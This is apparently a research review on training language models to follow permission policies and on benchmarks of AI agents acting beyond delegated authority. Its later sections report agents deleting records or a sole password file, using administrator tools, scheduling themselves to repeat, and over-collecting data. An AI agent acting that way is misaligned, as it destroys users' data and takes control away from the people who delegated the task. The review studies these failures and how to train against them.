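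Zeng tried to make Llama obey system prompts more often by using a steering vector. The vector was the average difference between Llama's activations in majority-opinion conflicts, where it usually obeyed the majority, and its activations in system–user conflicts. In the test, one instruction was to answer in fewer than five words and the other was to answer in more than 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer whether the short-answer instruction came from the system or the user.

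Zeng concludes that the vector increases instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. It may only make answers shorter, and random vectors also shortened them in one of the two arrangements. Either way, a probe score above 0.89 did not lead to a vector that controlled whom the model obeyed.

*Permit* had more success with a system that projects the activations at one layer onto 32 dimensions, adjusts them for the user's permission level and adds the change back to the original activations. Llama 3.1 8B leaked restricted information in 9.0% of its answers with written permission rules and in none with this system, which caused almost no loss of permitted information. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 42.2% to 2.5%.

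These are good results for protecting data, and they show that changing a model's activations can control what it reveals. But the team trained the 32 dimensions and the adjustments to produce permitted answers, so the results don't show that the unmodified model uses those activations when it processes a permission.

They also leave new policies untested. Each permission level needs its own trained adjustment (1,056 numbers in this setup), and an outside program chooses which one to apply. The team kept the test medical records out of training, but every permission level appeared in both training and testing. If the clinic added a new level, the system would have no adjustment for it until someone trained one.

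Zhang, Sun and colleagues avoid that training by averaging the activations for each department and steering a user's activations toward the average for that user's department. A new department still needs labelled examples. This steering may also add little security, since the rate of restricted terms in the output was 1.3% both with it switched off and at the recommended strength. Most of the protection may come from the other parts of the system, which push activations away from forbidden departments and refuse when activations lie too far from those of the user's own department.

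Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, come closest to isolating authorization in agents that act. They applied a frozen readout to an agent's activations just before it issued a command. The readout separated unauthorized actions from the same actions when authorized, so the type of action can't explain the difference, although the text granting the authority might. They call this result descriptive. Violations fell when they used the readout to block actions. The block operates outside the model, so this shows that the activations predict violations, but not that the agent uses the same signal to choose its actions.

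### A model that writes out its access check

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, make part of the decision visible by training models to write it down. The system prompt lists the user's permission labels, such as "biology". Documents and tools have labels too, and when the model answers from memory, it has to infer the label from the question. The user may have an answer only if the user's labels include every label that the answer requires. Before answering, the model writes three steps:

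1. The labels that the answer requires.
2. The labels that the user holds.
3. The decision, such as "match", "mismatch" or "no permission".

It then answers or gives a refusal that begins with "Sorry". The training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public, who have only a "public" label. The team used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

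They built access tests from five existing datasets. The last two columns compare the accuracy of Llama's answers to authorized users after ordinary fine-tuning and after training with the written check:

| Dataset | Labels | Training / test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous science) | 3 | 2,936 / 732 | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 11,233 / 2,809 | 69.5% | 62.9% |
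| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 100 | 2,262 / 2,036 | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| CovidQA (research on COVID-19) | 1,234 | 1,252 / 155 | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Mobile-Actions (phone commands) | 5 | 5,794 / 640 | 95.3% | 95.0% |

The models with the written check refused nearly all unauthorized requests. One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 6.5% of the public's questions on WMDP.

The team then plotted Llama's final-layer activations on WMDP. At the end of the prompt, the public's requests formed their own cluster both before and after training, while authorized and mismatched requests overlapped heavily. Once the trained model had written its check, the three kinds of request separated completely.

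The overlap makes *Permit*'s clusters weaker evidence of authorization inside the model. In WMDP, the label "biology" appears in authorized prompts when the question is about biology and in mismatched prompts when it is about something else. The label alone therefore doesn't determine whether a request is authorized, and the visible clusters disappear. Only requests from the public remain separate, and they have their own label.

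The plot can't prove that the decision was absent at the end of the prompt, because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two and may mostly show differences in topic. A probe trained at that point would be a better test, but the paper reports none. The later separation is easy to explain, since the model had just written "match" or "mismatch".

A second experiment gives stronger evidence about what determines the answer. Li, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B requests from authorized users, then altered the system prompt or one of the three written steps so that it contradicted the rest, for example by inserting a "mismatch" decision when the labels matched. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The final answer evidently follows the written check, with no separate judgment overriding it.

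This doesn't show whether the model, when nobody interferes, compares the labels or has memorized which pairs go together. The results of altering earlier steps are consistent with a real comparison, but every alteration made a valid request look invalid, so a model that refuses whenever its input seems inconsistent would behave the same way. The experiment needs two more conditions. In one, the tester would change a mismatch to a match and see whether the model reveals the answer. In the other, the tester would replace both labels with a different matching pair, which should leave the answer unchanged.

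With three labels, a user's label and a required label can form just nine pairs, which a model could easily memorize. CovidQA's 1,234 labels form about 1.5 million pairs, far more than its 1,252 training questions could cover. Success on CovidQA is therefore better evidence that the model checks whether the two labels are the same.

The paper reports no test on labels deliberately kept out of training. Some CovidQA labels may appear only in the test questions by chance, but the team doesn't count them or score them separately. The method also makes new labels awkward to add, because the team adds each label to the model's vocabulary as a new token before training. A label invented later would be a token the model had never processed.

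Reassigning existing labels is much easier. If the clinic used this design, it could give interns access to diagnoses by adding the diagnosis label to their system prompt. But all five datasets use the same rule for comparing labels. An explicit denial that overrides an inherited permission, like the one in Policy A, would require a different rule, and none of these experiments tests whether the model could apply one.

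## Choosing training that carries over to new policies

If every training example compares labels in the same way, a model gets no practice with any other rule. A trainer can address this by varying the policies, pairing examples so that only the policy differs, adding written reasoning, explaining the reasons for rules, or using RL instead of SFT. The most useful experiments on these choices involve games, mathematics and image moderation, so they are indirect evidence about permission rules.

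### Do SFT models memorize the rules?

Many researchers believe that SFT makes models memorize their training data, while RL teaches skills that transfer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) supported this view with two tasks whose rules changed after training.

In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, moving by compass direction ("northeast") in training and by turns ("slightly left") in the test. The prompt stated the current rule, much as a prompt can contain a policy.

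The team gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation. The table shows results under the changed rules. The card figures are the share of puzzles solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct:

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
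| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In navigation, more SFT nearly eliminated an ability the model already had, while RL improved it. On the card task, RL gained only about three points and the model still failed about 85% of the time, so "generalizes" overstates that result.

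RL's gains also depended on how much feedback the model got. A checking program told the model when an answer was wrong, and the model could try again. RL improved performance on the text version of the changed card game by 0.5 points with one check and by 6.0 points with ten. A permission-trained model normally gets a single attempt, because a clinic that had a program able to correct the model's decisions wouldn't need the model.

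The success of RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model rambled and every RL run failed, but after too much, it kept using the training rule and RL could not restore its performance on a new rule. Anyone planning to use RL should therefore keep the SFT stage short.

### Scoring by the old rules

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a specific reason for the SFT failures using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,981 Sokoban moves, always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models' success rates fell from over 90% to zero.

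The team then kept the new instructions in the prompt but accepted only the old names. The models succeeded 93% and 90% of the time. They could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as the names of the moves in each training example and explained them in the prompt. They also tried training on written reasoning, alone and together with the varied names. The table gives success rates for Qwen and Llama, in that order. "New names" is the average over three renamings, and the hardest puzzles have a larger grid and a second box:

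| Training | Familiar names | New names | New names, scored by the old rule | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% / 92% | 0% / 0% | 93% / 90% | 19% / 8% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% / 91% | 88% / 88% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 12% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% / 99% | 58% / 32% | 3% / 32% | 28% / 24% |
| SFT, reasoning and varied names | 100% / 99% | 98% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 30% |
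| RL after brief SFT | 90% / 43% | 67% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2% |

Varied names almost completely solved the renaming problem but did little for harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with those, and combining it with varied names worked best. Penalties that kept the model close to its original weights or predictions also helped with new names, but less than varied names did.

The card game reveals a limit of variety. Again, Qwen's result comes before Llama's:

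| Training | Face cards count as 10 (familiar) | All count as 5 or as 7 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% / 71% | 24% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| SFT, varied values | 78% / 82% | 71% / 68% | 7% / 6% |
| SFT, reasoning | 95% / 96% | 90% / 92% | 86% / 86% |
| SFT, reasoning and varied values | 96% / 97% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 93% / 92% | 84% / 85% | 80% / 76% |

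The last column shows the same rule change that Chu and colleagues tested. Varying the values alone barely helped with it, and no number above 10 had appeared in training. The variety helped the models learn to use the value stated in the prompt, but not to calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Similarly, a clinic model trained on many assignments of permissions may read a new assignment correctly and still fail on the first weekday limit it is given.

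Ignoring the new rule doesn't explain every failure. In the card game, Llama's score under the old rule was 68%, close to its 71% on the familiar game, but Qwen's was only 1%. Qwen had some other problem with the changed game, even though it solved about a quarter of the puzzles when face cards counted as 5 or 7.

The comparison with RL is weaker than it looks. The team chose the version of each model with the best average across the test conditions, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. Llama's RL run also did poorly even on familiar Sokoban puzzles. RL contributed to the best SFT results too, because the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with RL on each task. The team sampled 16 answers per question from that model and kept the correct ones.

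### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons between SFT and RL often use different amounts of data for each. RL trains on all of the several answers a model produces to each question, while SFT usually trains on one correct answer per question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and testing it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics.

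RL, with eight answers per problem, raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer to each of about 15,000 problems did worse. The team then built three other SFT datasets to match what the RL run had used:

- About 10,000 examples, with one correct answer to each problem that the RL run had solved at least once.
- About 39,000 examples, with as many correct answers to each problem as the RL run had produced.
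- About 138,000 examples, which added some 98,000 wrong answers to match RL's total.

SFT came close to RL with 39,000 examples and matched it with 138,000. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the answers in the largest dataset came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. So SFT can pass on a skill learned through RL, but this experiment doesn't show that a model would have learned it through SFT alone.

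Wrong answers may have helped because they contained correct intermediate steps. If so, the benefit would not carry over to a permission dataset with one-word answers, since a wrong "permit" contains no intermediate steps.

Answer format may also explain some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. The fine-tuned model's score is far below guessing, which suggests that most of its answers were unusable. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a benchmark with a similar jump, account for 5.7 of the ten points that RL added to the average.

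The larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues labelled 138 methods in the training answers and found that models trained on more data used the rare ones more often, and more often correctly, on benchmarks outside mathematics.

They also proved a related result for a simple one-layer model in which each question has *K* solution methods. If the methods needed in the test each make up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers, the SFT model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*³ as *K* grows. If each makes up at most 1/*K*, the model is right at most half the time. RL learns all the methods equally well in this setup. Real models are far more complicated, but the result is a good reason to check that no type of rule is rare in the training data.

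None of these three studies tests permissions, but they suggest that the contents of the dataset matter at least as much as the choice between SFT and RL. Permission training has an advantage here because a program can generate thousands of policies and compute the correct decisions and the steps behind them. SFT on varied policies is therefore a sensible place to start, especially since RL added little in most of Fu and Liu's tests.

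### Matched pairs of policies

The image-moderation study *PolicyShiftGuard* trains a model on both varied policies and matched pairs, then tests it on policies kept out of training. Each prompt contains an image and seven policies, one for each risk category, such as privacy or violence. The model must block the image if it violates any of the policies.

The team separated the facts about an image from the decision. Three models recorded details such as whether a licence plate was visible, and a program applied the policies to the majority answer. The models agreed on 97.5% of the details. As with a policy engine, the correct decision for an image changes only when the rules change.

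The team trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first was SFT on 3,000 examples under 16 policies. They shuffled the order of the policies, their identifiers and the category numbers, and updated the answers to match, so the models couldn't rely on a policy's position or label.

The second stage used 1,908 pairs of prompts, built partly from extra policies that appear in no test. Both prompts in a pair show the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other has a policy that permits it. Besides the usual loss for each answer, the training adds a pair loss:

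loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(*q*₊) − *s*(*q*₋)])

Here *q*₊ is the prompt that should lead to a block, *q*₋ is the prompt that should not, *s* is the model's score for answering "block", and *m* is the required gap between the two scores. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 2.0 for *q*₊ and 1.7 for *q*₋, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is 1 however well it recognizes the image.

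The test has 1,000 cases under the 16 policies from the first stage and 1,000 under 12 held-out policies. As before, the paired score counts a pair of conflicting policies only if the model is right under both:

| Model | F1, trained policies | F1, held-out policies | Paired score, trained policies | Paired score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
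| 3B after training | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| 7B before training | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 7B after training | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

Gemini-3-Flash is a general Google model without this training, so all 28 policies were equally new to it.

The F1 scores on held-out policies are hard to interpret because half the cases require a block. A model that blocked everything would have an F1 of 66.7, almost the same as the trained 7B model. The paired scores show that the 7B model did much better than blocking everything. It judged 69.9% of the held-out cases correctly, compared with 50.7% before training. The trained 3B model judged 61.1% correctly, and people judged about 90% correctly.

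Training also raised the 7B model's F1 on two other image benchmarks, from 41.7 to 64.1 on UnSafeBench and from 48.7 to 61.7 on SafeEditBench.

### A policy with the opposite default

Much of the 7B model's drop comes from one held-out policy, a privacy policy for a bank's identity checks that blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. The privacy policies in training instead listed what to block, which always included identity documents, and allowed everything else.

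The 7B model was right 90.6% of the time under the privacy policies it was trained on, but only 15.3% under the bank's policy. It had scored 4.7% on the bank's policy before training, so training barely helped, though it did not cause the failure. Gemini-3-Flash scored 92.0% on the same policy, so the policy was clear enough for a capable model to follow. Nearly all of the bank cases appear to require a block, so the 7B model let through most of the images it should have stopped.

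The paper doesn't explain this result. The reversed default is a likely cause, though the changed treatment of identity documents could also have contributed. Either way, the result is a warning for the clinic, because Policy A also denies whatever no rule permits.

The published accuracies for each category make it possible to recalculate the totals without privacy:

| Model | Accuracy on trained policies, without privacy | Accuracy on held-out policies, without privacy |
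|---|---|---|
| 3B after training | 85% | 70% |
| 7B after training | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69% | 76% |

Outside privacy, the 7B model transferred well and slightly outperformed Gemini-3-Flash. The 3B model, given the same training, still lost about 15 points.

The held-out paired scores probably leave out the bank's policy, because a pair needs two policies in the same category that disagree about an image, and the held-out set has only one privacy policy. That would explain why the 7B model's paired score stayed so high, and how it could exceed the model's accuracy even though a pair is harder to get right than a single case. The score of 70.4 is therefore good evidence about the categories it covers, but not about policies with an unfamiliar default.

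### What each part of the training added

The team also trained versions without some of the components. The table gives F1 averaged over the trained and held-out policies:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, fixed presentation of policies | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| First stage, randomized presentation | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

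Compared with stopping after the first stage, the complete training improved the 7B model by 4.0 points and the 3B model by 0.9. Most of the 17.7 points that the pair loss appears to add to the 7B model make up for a drop caused by the rest of the second stage. Ordinary SFT on matched pairs made both models worse than no second stage, so pairs alone are evidently not enough, at least with this recipe.

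The second stage raised the 7B model's paired score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered its paired score on the trained policies from 83.1 to 73.8. A trainer who tested only on the trained policies would have stopped too early. By contrast, the 3B model's paired score on held-out policies fell slightly, from 52.2 to 50.5.

Randomized presentation also had mixed effects, raising the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowering its held-out paired score by 9.7. Shuffling names and positions removes a shortcut but doesn't give the model examples in which a different rule changes the decision.

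The repeated tests in *PolicyShiftGuard* all use the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Han and colleagues' repeated runs varied widely, so the smaller differences in *PolicyShiftGuard* could easily be due to chance.

### When written reasoning helps

Written reasoning greatly improved the game-playing models but made the image models worse. After the first stage, the 7B image model had an average F1 of 64.0 when it explained itself before answering and 72.9 when it answered immediately. Further RL training raised the reasoning version's score only to 64.6. The version that answered immediately used the pair loss instead, so these scores aren't a clean comparison of SFT and RL.

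The source of the reasoning may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues had a model work towards an answer and kept the attempts that succeeded. For the image model, another model was given the correct answer and wrote a three-sentence justification. Such a justification can be accurate without including the steps needed to find the answer. The tasks also differ, since a card puzzle requires searching through possible formulas, while an image decision can depend mainly on noticing a detail.

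Reasoning did help some general models apply policies when they had no training on this task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average paired score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, though each decision took about 13 seconds instead of 0.12.

For permissions, the policy engine can supply the real steps behind a decision by listing the rules that match the request, marking which permit and which deny, applying the convention for conflicts, and giving the result. *Chain-of-Authorization* trains models on a simpler written check that always compares labels in the same way. A trainer who varies the policies should vary the steps to match, or the model may learn to write the same check for every policy.

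### Training answers with no visible rule

*TRAP* shows what a model does when it can't find the rule behind its training answers. In one experiment, small models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters read job applications and had to produce each applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from six details in the application. The experiment used the same applications at all five levels of rule difficulty.

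The models learned only the easiest rule, and their accuracy on new applicants ranged from about 30% to 100%. With the harder rules, they tied numbers to individual applicants instead. The models had memorized very little when training stopped at the best validation score, but after longer training at the second-hardest level, the two larger models could reproduce the exact numbers of 15% to 20% of the training applicants from only a name and an application ID.

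A permission-trained model can read its rules, but if the prompt lacks information that determines the decision, the model can fit that example only by memorizing it. This could happen if the software cuts off a long policy or if the label depends on an exception that nobody wrote down. A trainer can avoid this by running the policy engine on exactly the rules that reach the model and removing any example where the engine's decision differs from the label.

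Rare cases need particular attention because models can memorize them while the overall validation score is still improving. The team mixed 20 examples with random numbers as answers into a set of 2,000 otherwise learnable ones. The models memorized those 20 much more strongly than when they trained on them alone. The learnable examples kept the overall validation score improving for about ten passes through the data instead of one, and each pass gave the models another chance to memorize the random answers.

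A clinic that watches only overall accuracy could make the same mistake with a rare type of rule, such as delegation. Its model could keep improving on simple permissions while memorizing the few delegation examples. The trainer should measure accuracy on each type of rule separately, using policies that aren't in the training set.

*TRAP* also proposes a remedy, which trains a reference model on the other half of the data. The training loss for each token then becomes

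−log *p* + *w* · max(0, log *p* − log *p*_ref − ε)

where *p* is the probability that the main model gives the correct token, *p*_ref is the reference model's probability, ε is a tolerance and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when the main model becomes much more confident than a model that never saw the example. It greatly reduced memorization at little cost to performance. For permissions, a trainer could put different policies in the two halves, so that the penalty falls on answers that only one half supports. The paper doesn't test this, or whether less memorization leads to better decisions under new rules.

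### Teaching the reasons for rules

A policy can also explain its rules. Suppose the clinic writes, "Interns may not read diagnoses, because they have not completed privacy training." The reason could help a model decide unclear cases, such as whether interns may read a medication list from which anyone could guess the diagnosis.

Each policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* names its setting and a guiding principle, and a few give reasons for individual rules. One policy, for example, blocks images of beef because cows are sacred in Hinduism. But the team did not train a model on policies without these explanations, so it is unclear whether they helped.

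OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a related method, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. This may help the model apply a rule to an unfamiliar request, but the rules are stored in its weights, so the clinic would have to retrain the model to change them.

Including the reasons for rules in training also carries a risk in access control. For example, a rule might deny interns access because they haven't had privacy training. If an intern writes, "I finished my privacy training yesterday," the reason no longer seems to apply, but the rule is still in force. A model that gives the reason too much weight would grant access that only an administrator should grant. If a trainer includes reasons, some examples should contain a persuasive argument against a rule that is still in force, with "deny" as the answer. The trainer can also change the reasons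 while keeping the rules fixed, and check that decisions in clear cases stay the same.

### A training set for the clinic

If the clinic wants a model that can switch from Policy A to Policy B without retraining, it should train the model on program-generated policies and keep Policies A and B for the final test.

The basic unit could be a group of eight examples, made from two versions of one policy and four requests. Here is one from an imaginary warehouse:

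- Pickers may read item names and shelf numbers.
- Trainees inherit the pickers' permissions.
- Trainees may not read shelf numbers.

The prompt says that denials override permissions and that the warehouse denies anything no rule permits. The second version changes "may not" to "may" in the last rule. A trainee makes all four requests:

| Request | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| "Show the shelf number of item 88" | Deny | Permit |
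| "Where can I find item 88?" | Deny | Permit |
| "What is item 88 called?" | Permit | Permit |
| "What does the supplier charge for item 88?" | Deny | Deny |

The group contains four permits and four denials. A model that ignores the policy gets at most six of the eight right, and at most half of those from the first two requests. The last two requests teach the model that changing the policy doesn't always change the answer.

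With 1,500 groups, the clinic would have 12,000 examples, about as many as Almheiri and colleagues used for two of their datasets. These settings are a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested this exact mixture:

| Feature | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Names and order | New role and column names in each group, with the rules shuffled | Stops the model from relying on names or positions |
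| Direction of the edit | Half the groups add a permission and half remove one | Gives equal practice with both kinds of change |
| Default | 1,000 groups deny what no rule mentions, and 500 permit it | Makes the model read which default applies |
| Types of rule | At least 300 groups each for inheritance, denials, delegation and time limits | Keeps any type from being rare |
| Combinations | All pairs of rule types and three of the four triples | Leaves one triple for testing |
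| Length | Every prompt fits within the model's input limit | Keeps the deciding rule in view |

The 500 groups that permit by default could make the model permit requests it should deny. If false permits rise on policies that deny by default, the clinic should reduce the share of these groups in the training data.

For the first group, the written check before the answer could be: "Shelf number requested. Rule 2 permits it through inheritance. Rule 3 denies it. Denials override permissions. Deny." The engine can produce this text from its calculation, so no model needs to generate an explanation afterwards.

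To find out which choices help, the clinic should train several versions on 12,000 examples each:

1. One policy in every prompt, with answers only.
2. Varied policies without matched versions, with answers only.
3. The matched groups, with answers only.
4. The matched groups, with answers only and a pair loss.
5. The matched groups, with the written check.

The pair loss fits the fourth version best because the model's first word is its decision. In the fifth, the score for "deny" depends on the reasoning the model has just written. The clinic should train each version three times and use another 100 invented policies to decide when to stop, scoring each type of rule separately.

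RL could then start from an early checkpoint of the best version. A simple reward might be +1 for a correct decision, −1 for a false denial and −3 for a false permit. This reward favors refusal when the model is unsure, so the clinic would have to watch for a rise in false denials.

For the final test, the clinic can use Policies A and B and 300 policies from a different program. The most informative comparison is between the first two versions of the model on requests whose answers the policy reverses. If both versions do equally badly, varying the policies has not taught the model to use the rules. If the second version does much better on invented policies but still refuses interns' requests for diagnoses under Policy B, the clinic should check whether its real rules differ from the invented ones in wording, length or type.

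## Testing agents that act on delegated authority

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database connection or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. When it makes a mistake about authority, it can change or destroy data as well as reveal it.

Suppose Dr Lind, a clinician, asks the clinic's agent to "find the duplicate patient records and send me a list". The agent uses an account that can edit the database. It finds 14 duplicates, sends the list and then deletes the records. Even if all 14 were duplicates, Dr Lind never asked for deletions and may have wanted to check the list before any records were deleted.

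A policy engine wouldn't have stopped the deletion, because the account has permission to delete records. The clinic's policy sets the outer limit on what the agent may do, but Dr Lind can delegate less than that. Here Dr Lind set the narrower limit in an ordinary sentence, by asking for a list and not mentioning deletion.

The decision also recurs before every tool call. It still depends on the policy π, the user *u* and the request *q*, but now also on the proposed call *c* and the current state of the system *s*:

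*f*(π, *u*, *q*, *c*, *s*) ∈ {permit, deny}

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its authority at each step, and the errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized. For each case, they wrote an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that go beyond the instruction. In the clinic example, the instruction is Dr Lind's sentence, the criterion is a correct list, and the forbidden action is deleting a record.

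The team expanded the cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. For example, the authorized method sometimes takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The simulated environment never blocks the forbidden action, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. The agent can always finish the task in an authorized way.

The team tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. That makes 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Several comparisons help explain the total:

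| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary pressure / malicious instructions in the material | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Unauthorized action does direct harm / does none | 17.9% / 20.8% |

The last two rows come from matched pairs of tasks, and the difference in the last row was not statistically significant.

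Extra reasoning made no overall difference here, although it had helped some models apply written policies. One possible reason is that many of these tasks don't state the limit, so the model has no rule to reason from.

Agents that consulted the user had a lower violation rate, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but this is a correlation. Asking could well prevent some violations, because the simulated user refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes. But agents may also ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice. An experiment that randomly removed the option to ask would separate these explanations.

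Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That claim is too strong, because every task is based on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped. However, the benchmark counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it misses any others.

The tasks also share only 44 original cases. If each case had the same number of runs and ρ within a case were 0.1, the 6,864 runs would be equivalent to about 416 independent ones.

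### Stated and unstated limits

Agents exceed their authority much less often when the user states its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one stated what the user authorized. Claude Code took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of runs with that statement and 17.1% of runs without it.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent for help tidying a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the settings file.

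The clinic should test agents both with and without the limit stated. Qu and colleagues argue that stating the limit spoils the test, because the agent can match its actions to the text instead of inferring the boundary. That is true of a test of inference, but permission training is supposed to teach agents to follow written limits. An agent that succeeds only when the limit is stated can apply a written limit but can't reliably infer an unwritten one.

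*OverAct* (2026) found a similar effect on access to data. As requests became less specific, the seven models it tested accessed much more information than the requests strictly required.

The harness can matter as much as the model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% of runs with OpenHands, which requests confirmation before continuing, and in as many as 27.7% with another harness. In AuthorizationBench, the averages for the three harnesses, including OpenHands, were all between 18.1% and 19.7%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the tasks or settings. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning therefore requires using the same harness before and after.

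### Four boundaries an agent can cross

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that expand their own authority while pursuing a user's goal, without an attacker. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark covers four kinds of boundary, which Dr Lind's agent could cross as follows:

- Data: it opens diagnoses, although names and birth dates are enough to find duplicates.
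- Tools: it uses an export tool reserved for administrators.
- Scope: it deletes the duplicates.
- Time: it schedules itself to repeat the search every week.

Each of the 648 samples has an authorized route that takes some effort and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The results of an authorized step often contain a detail that makes the shortcut look like a natural next move. The team tested 13 models, and these eight cover the range of results:

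| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
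| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

More capable models generally crossed more boundaries, partly because a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest violation rate but completed only about a quarter of the tasks. The last column is therefore the most useful, and Ministral-3-14B scores highest in it.

How the team selected tasks could also affect the ranking. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary. Four of the eight runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which then had the highest crossing rate in the test. The other four used Llama 3.3 70B, which had a low rate, so selection can't explain all the differences. The benchmark is a stress test, as Cao and colleagues say, so its rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

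For 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models completed the task without crossing a boundary, so most violations were avoidable in principle. It is less clear whether the remaining tasks have a workable authorized route. A reviewer audited 20 random samples and found the authorized route feasible in only 14.

The violations also usually recurred when a task was rerun. The three models that crossed boundaries most often did so in about 83% to 86% of their runs on tasks where they did so at least once.

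Agents usually collected too much data in the first half of a run and expanded the task or its duration in the second half. A test that stops when the agent delivers its answer would miss Dr Lind's deletions.

Changing the harness did not solve the problem. With a harness that separates planning from execution, the share of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's runs that crossed a boundary fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that crossed none, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

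### Missing information or a missing concept

An agent may exceed its authority because it doesn't understand authorization, or because nobody told it who authorized what. Agents with long-term memory often lack this information. They condense past conversations into short notes, and a note such as "the user lives in Seattle" may not record whether the user said so or the agent read it in a document.

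*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem with 350 matched pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, followed later by the same task, such as updating the user's profile. In one, the user states the claim directly, which authorizes the update. In the other, the claim comes only from a source that can't authorize the update, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion.

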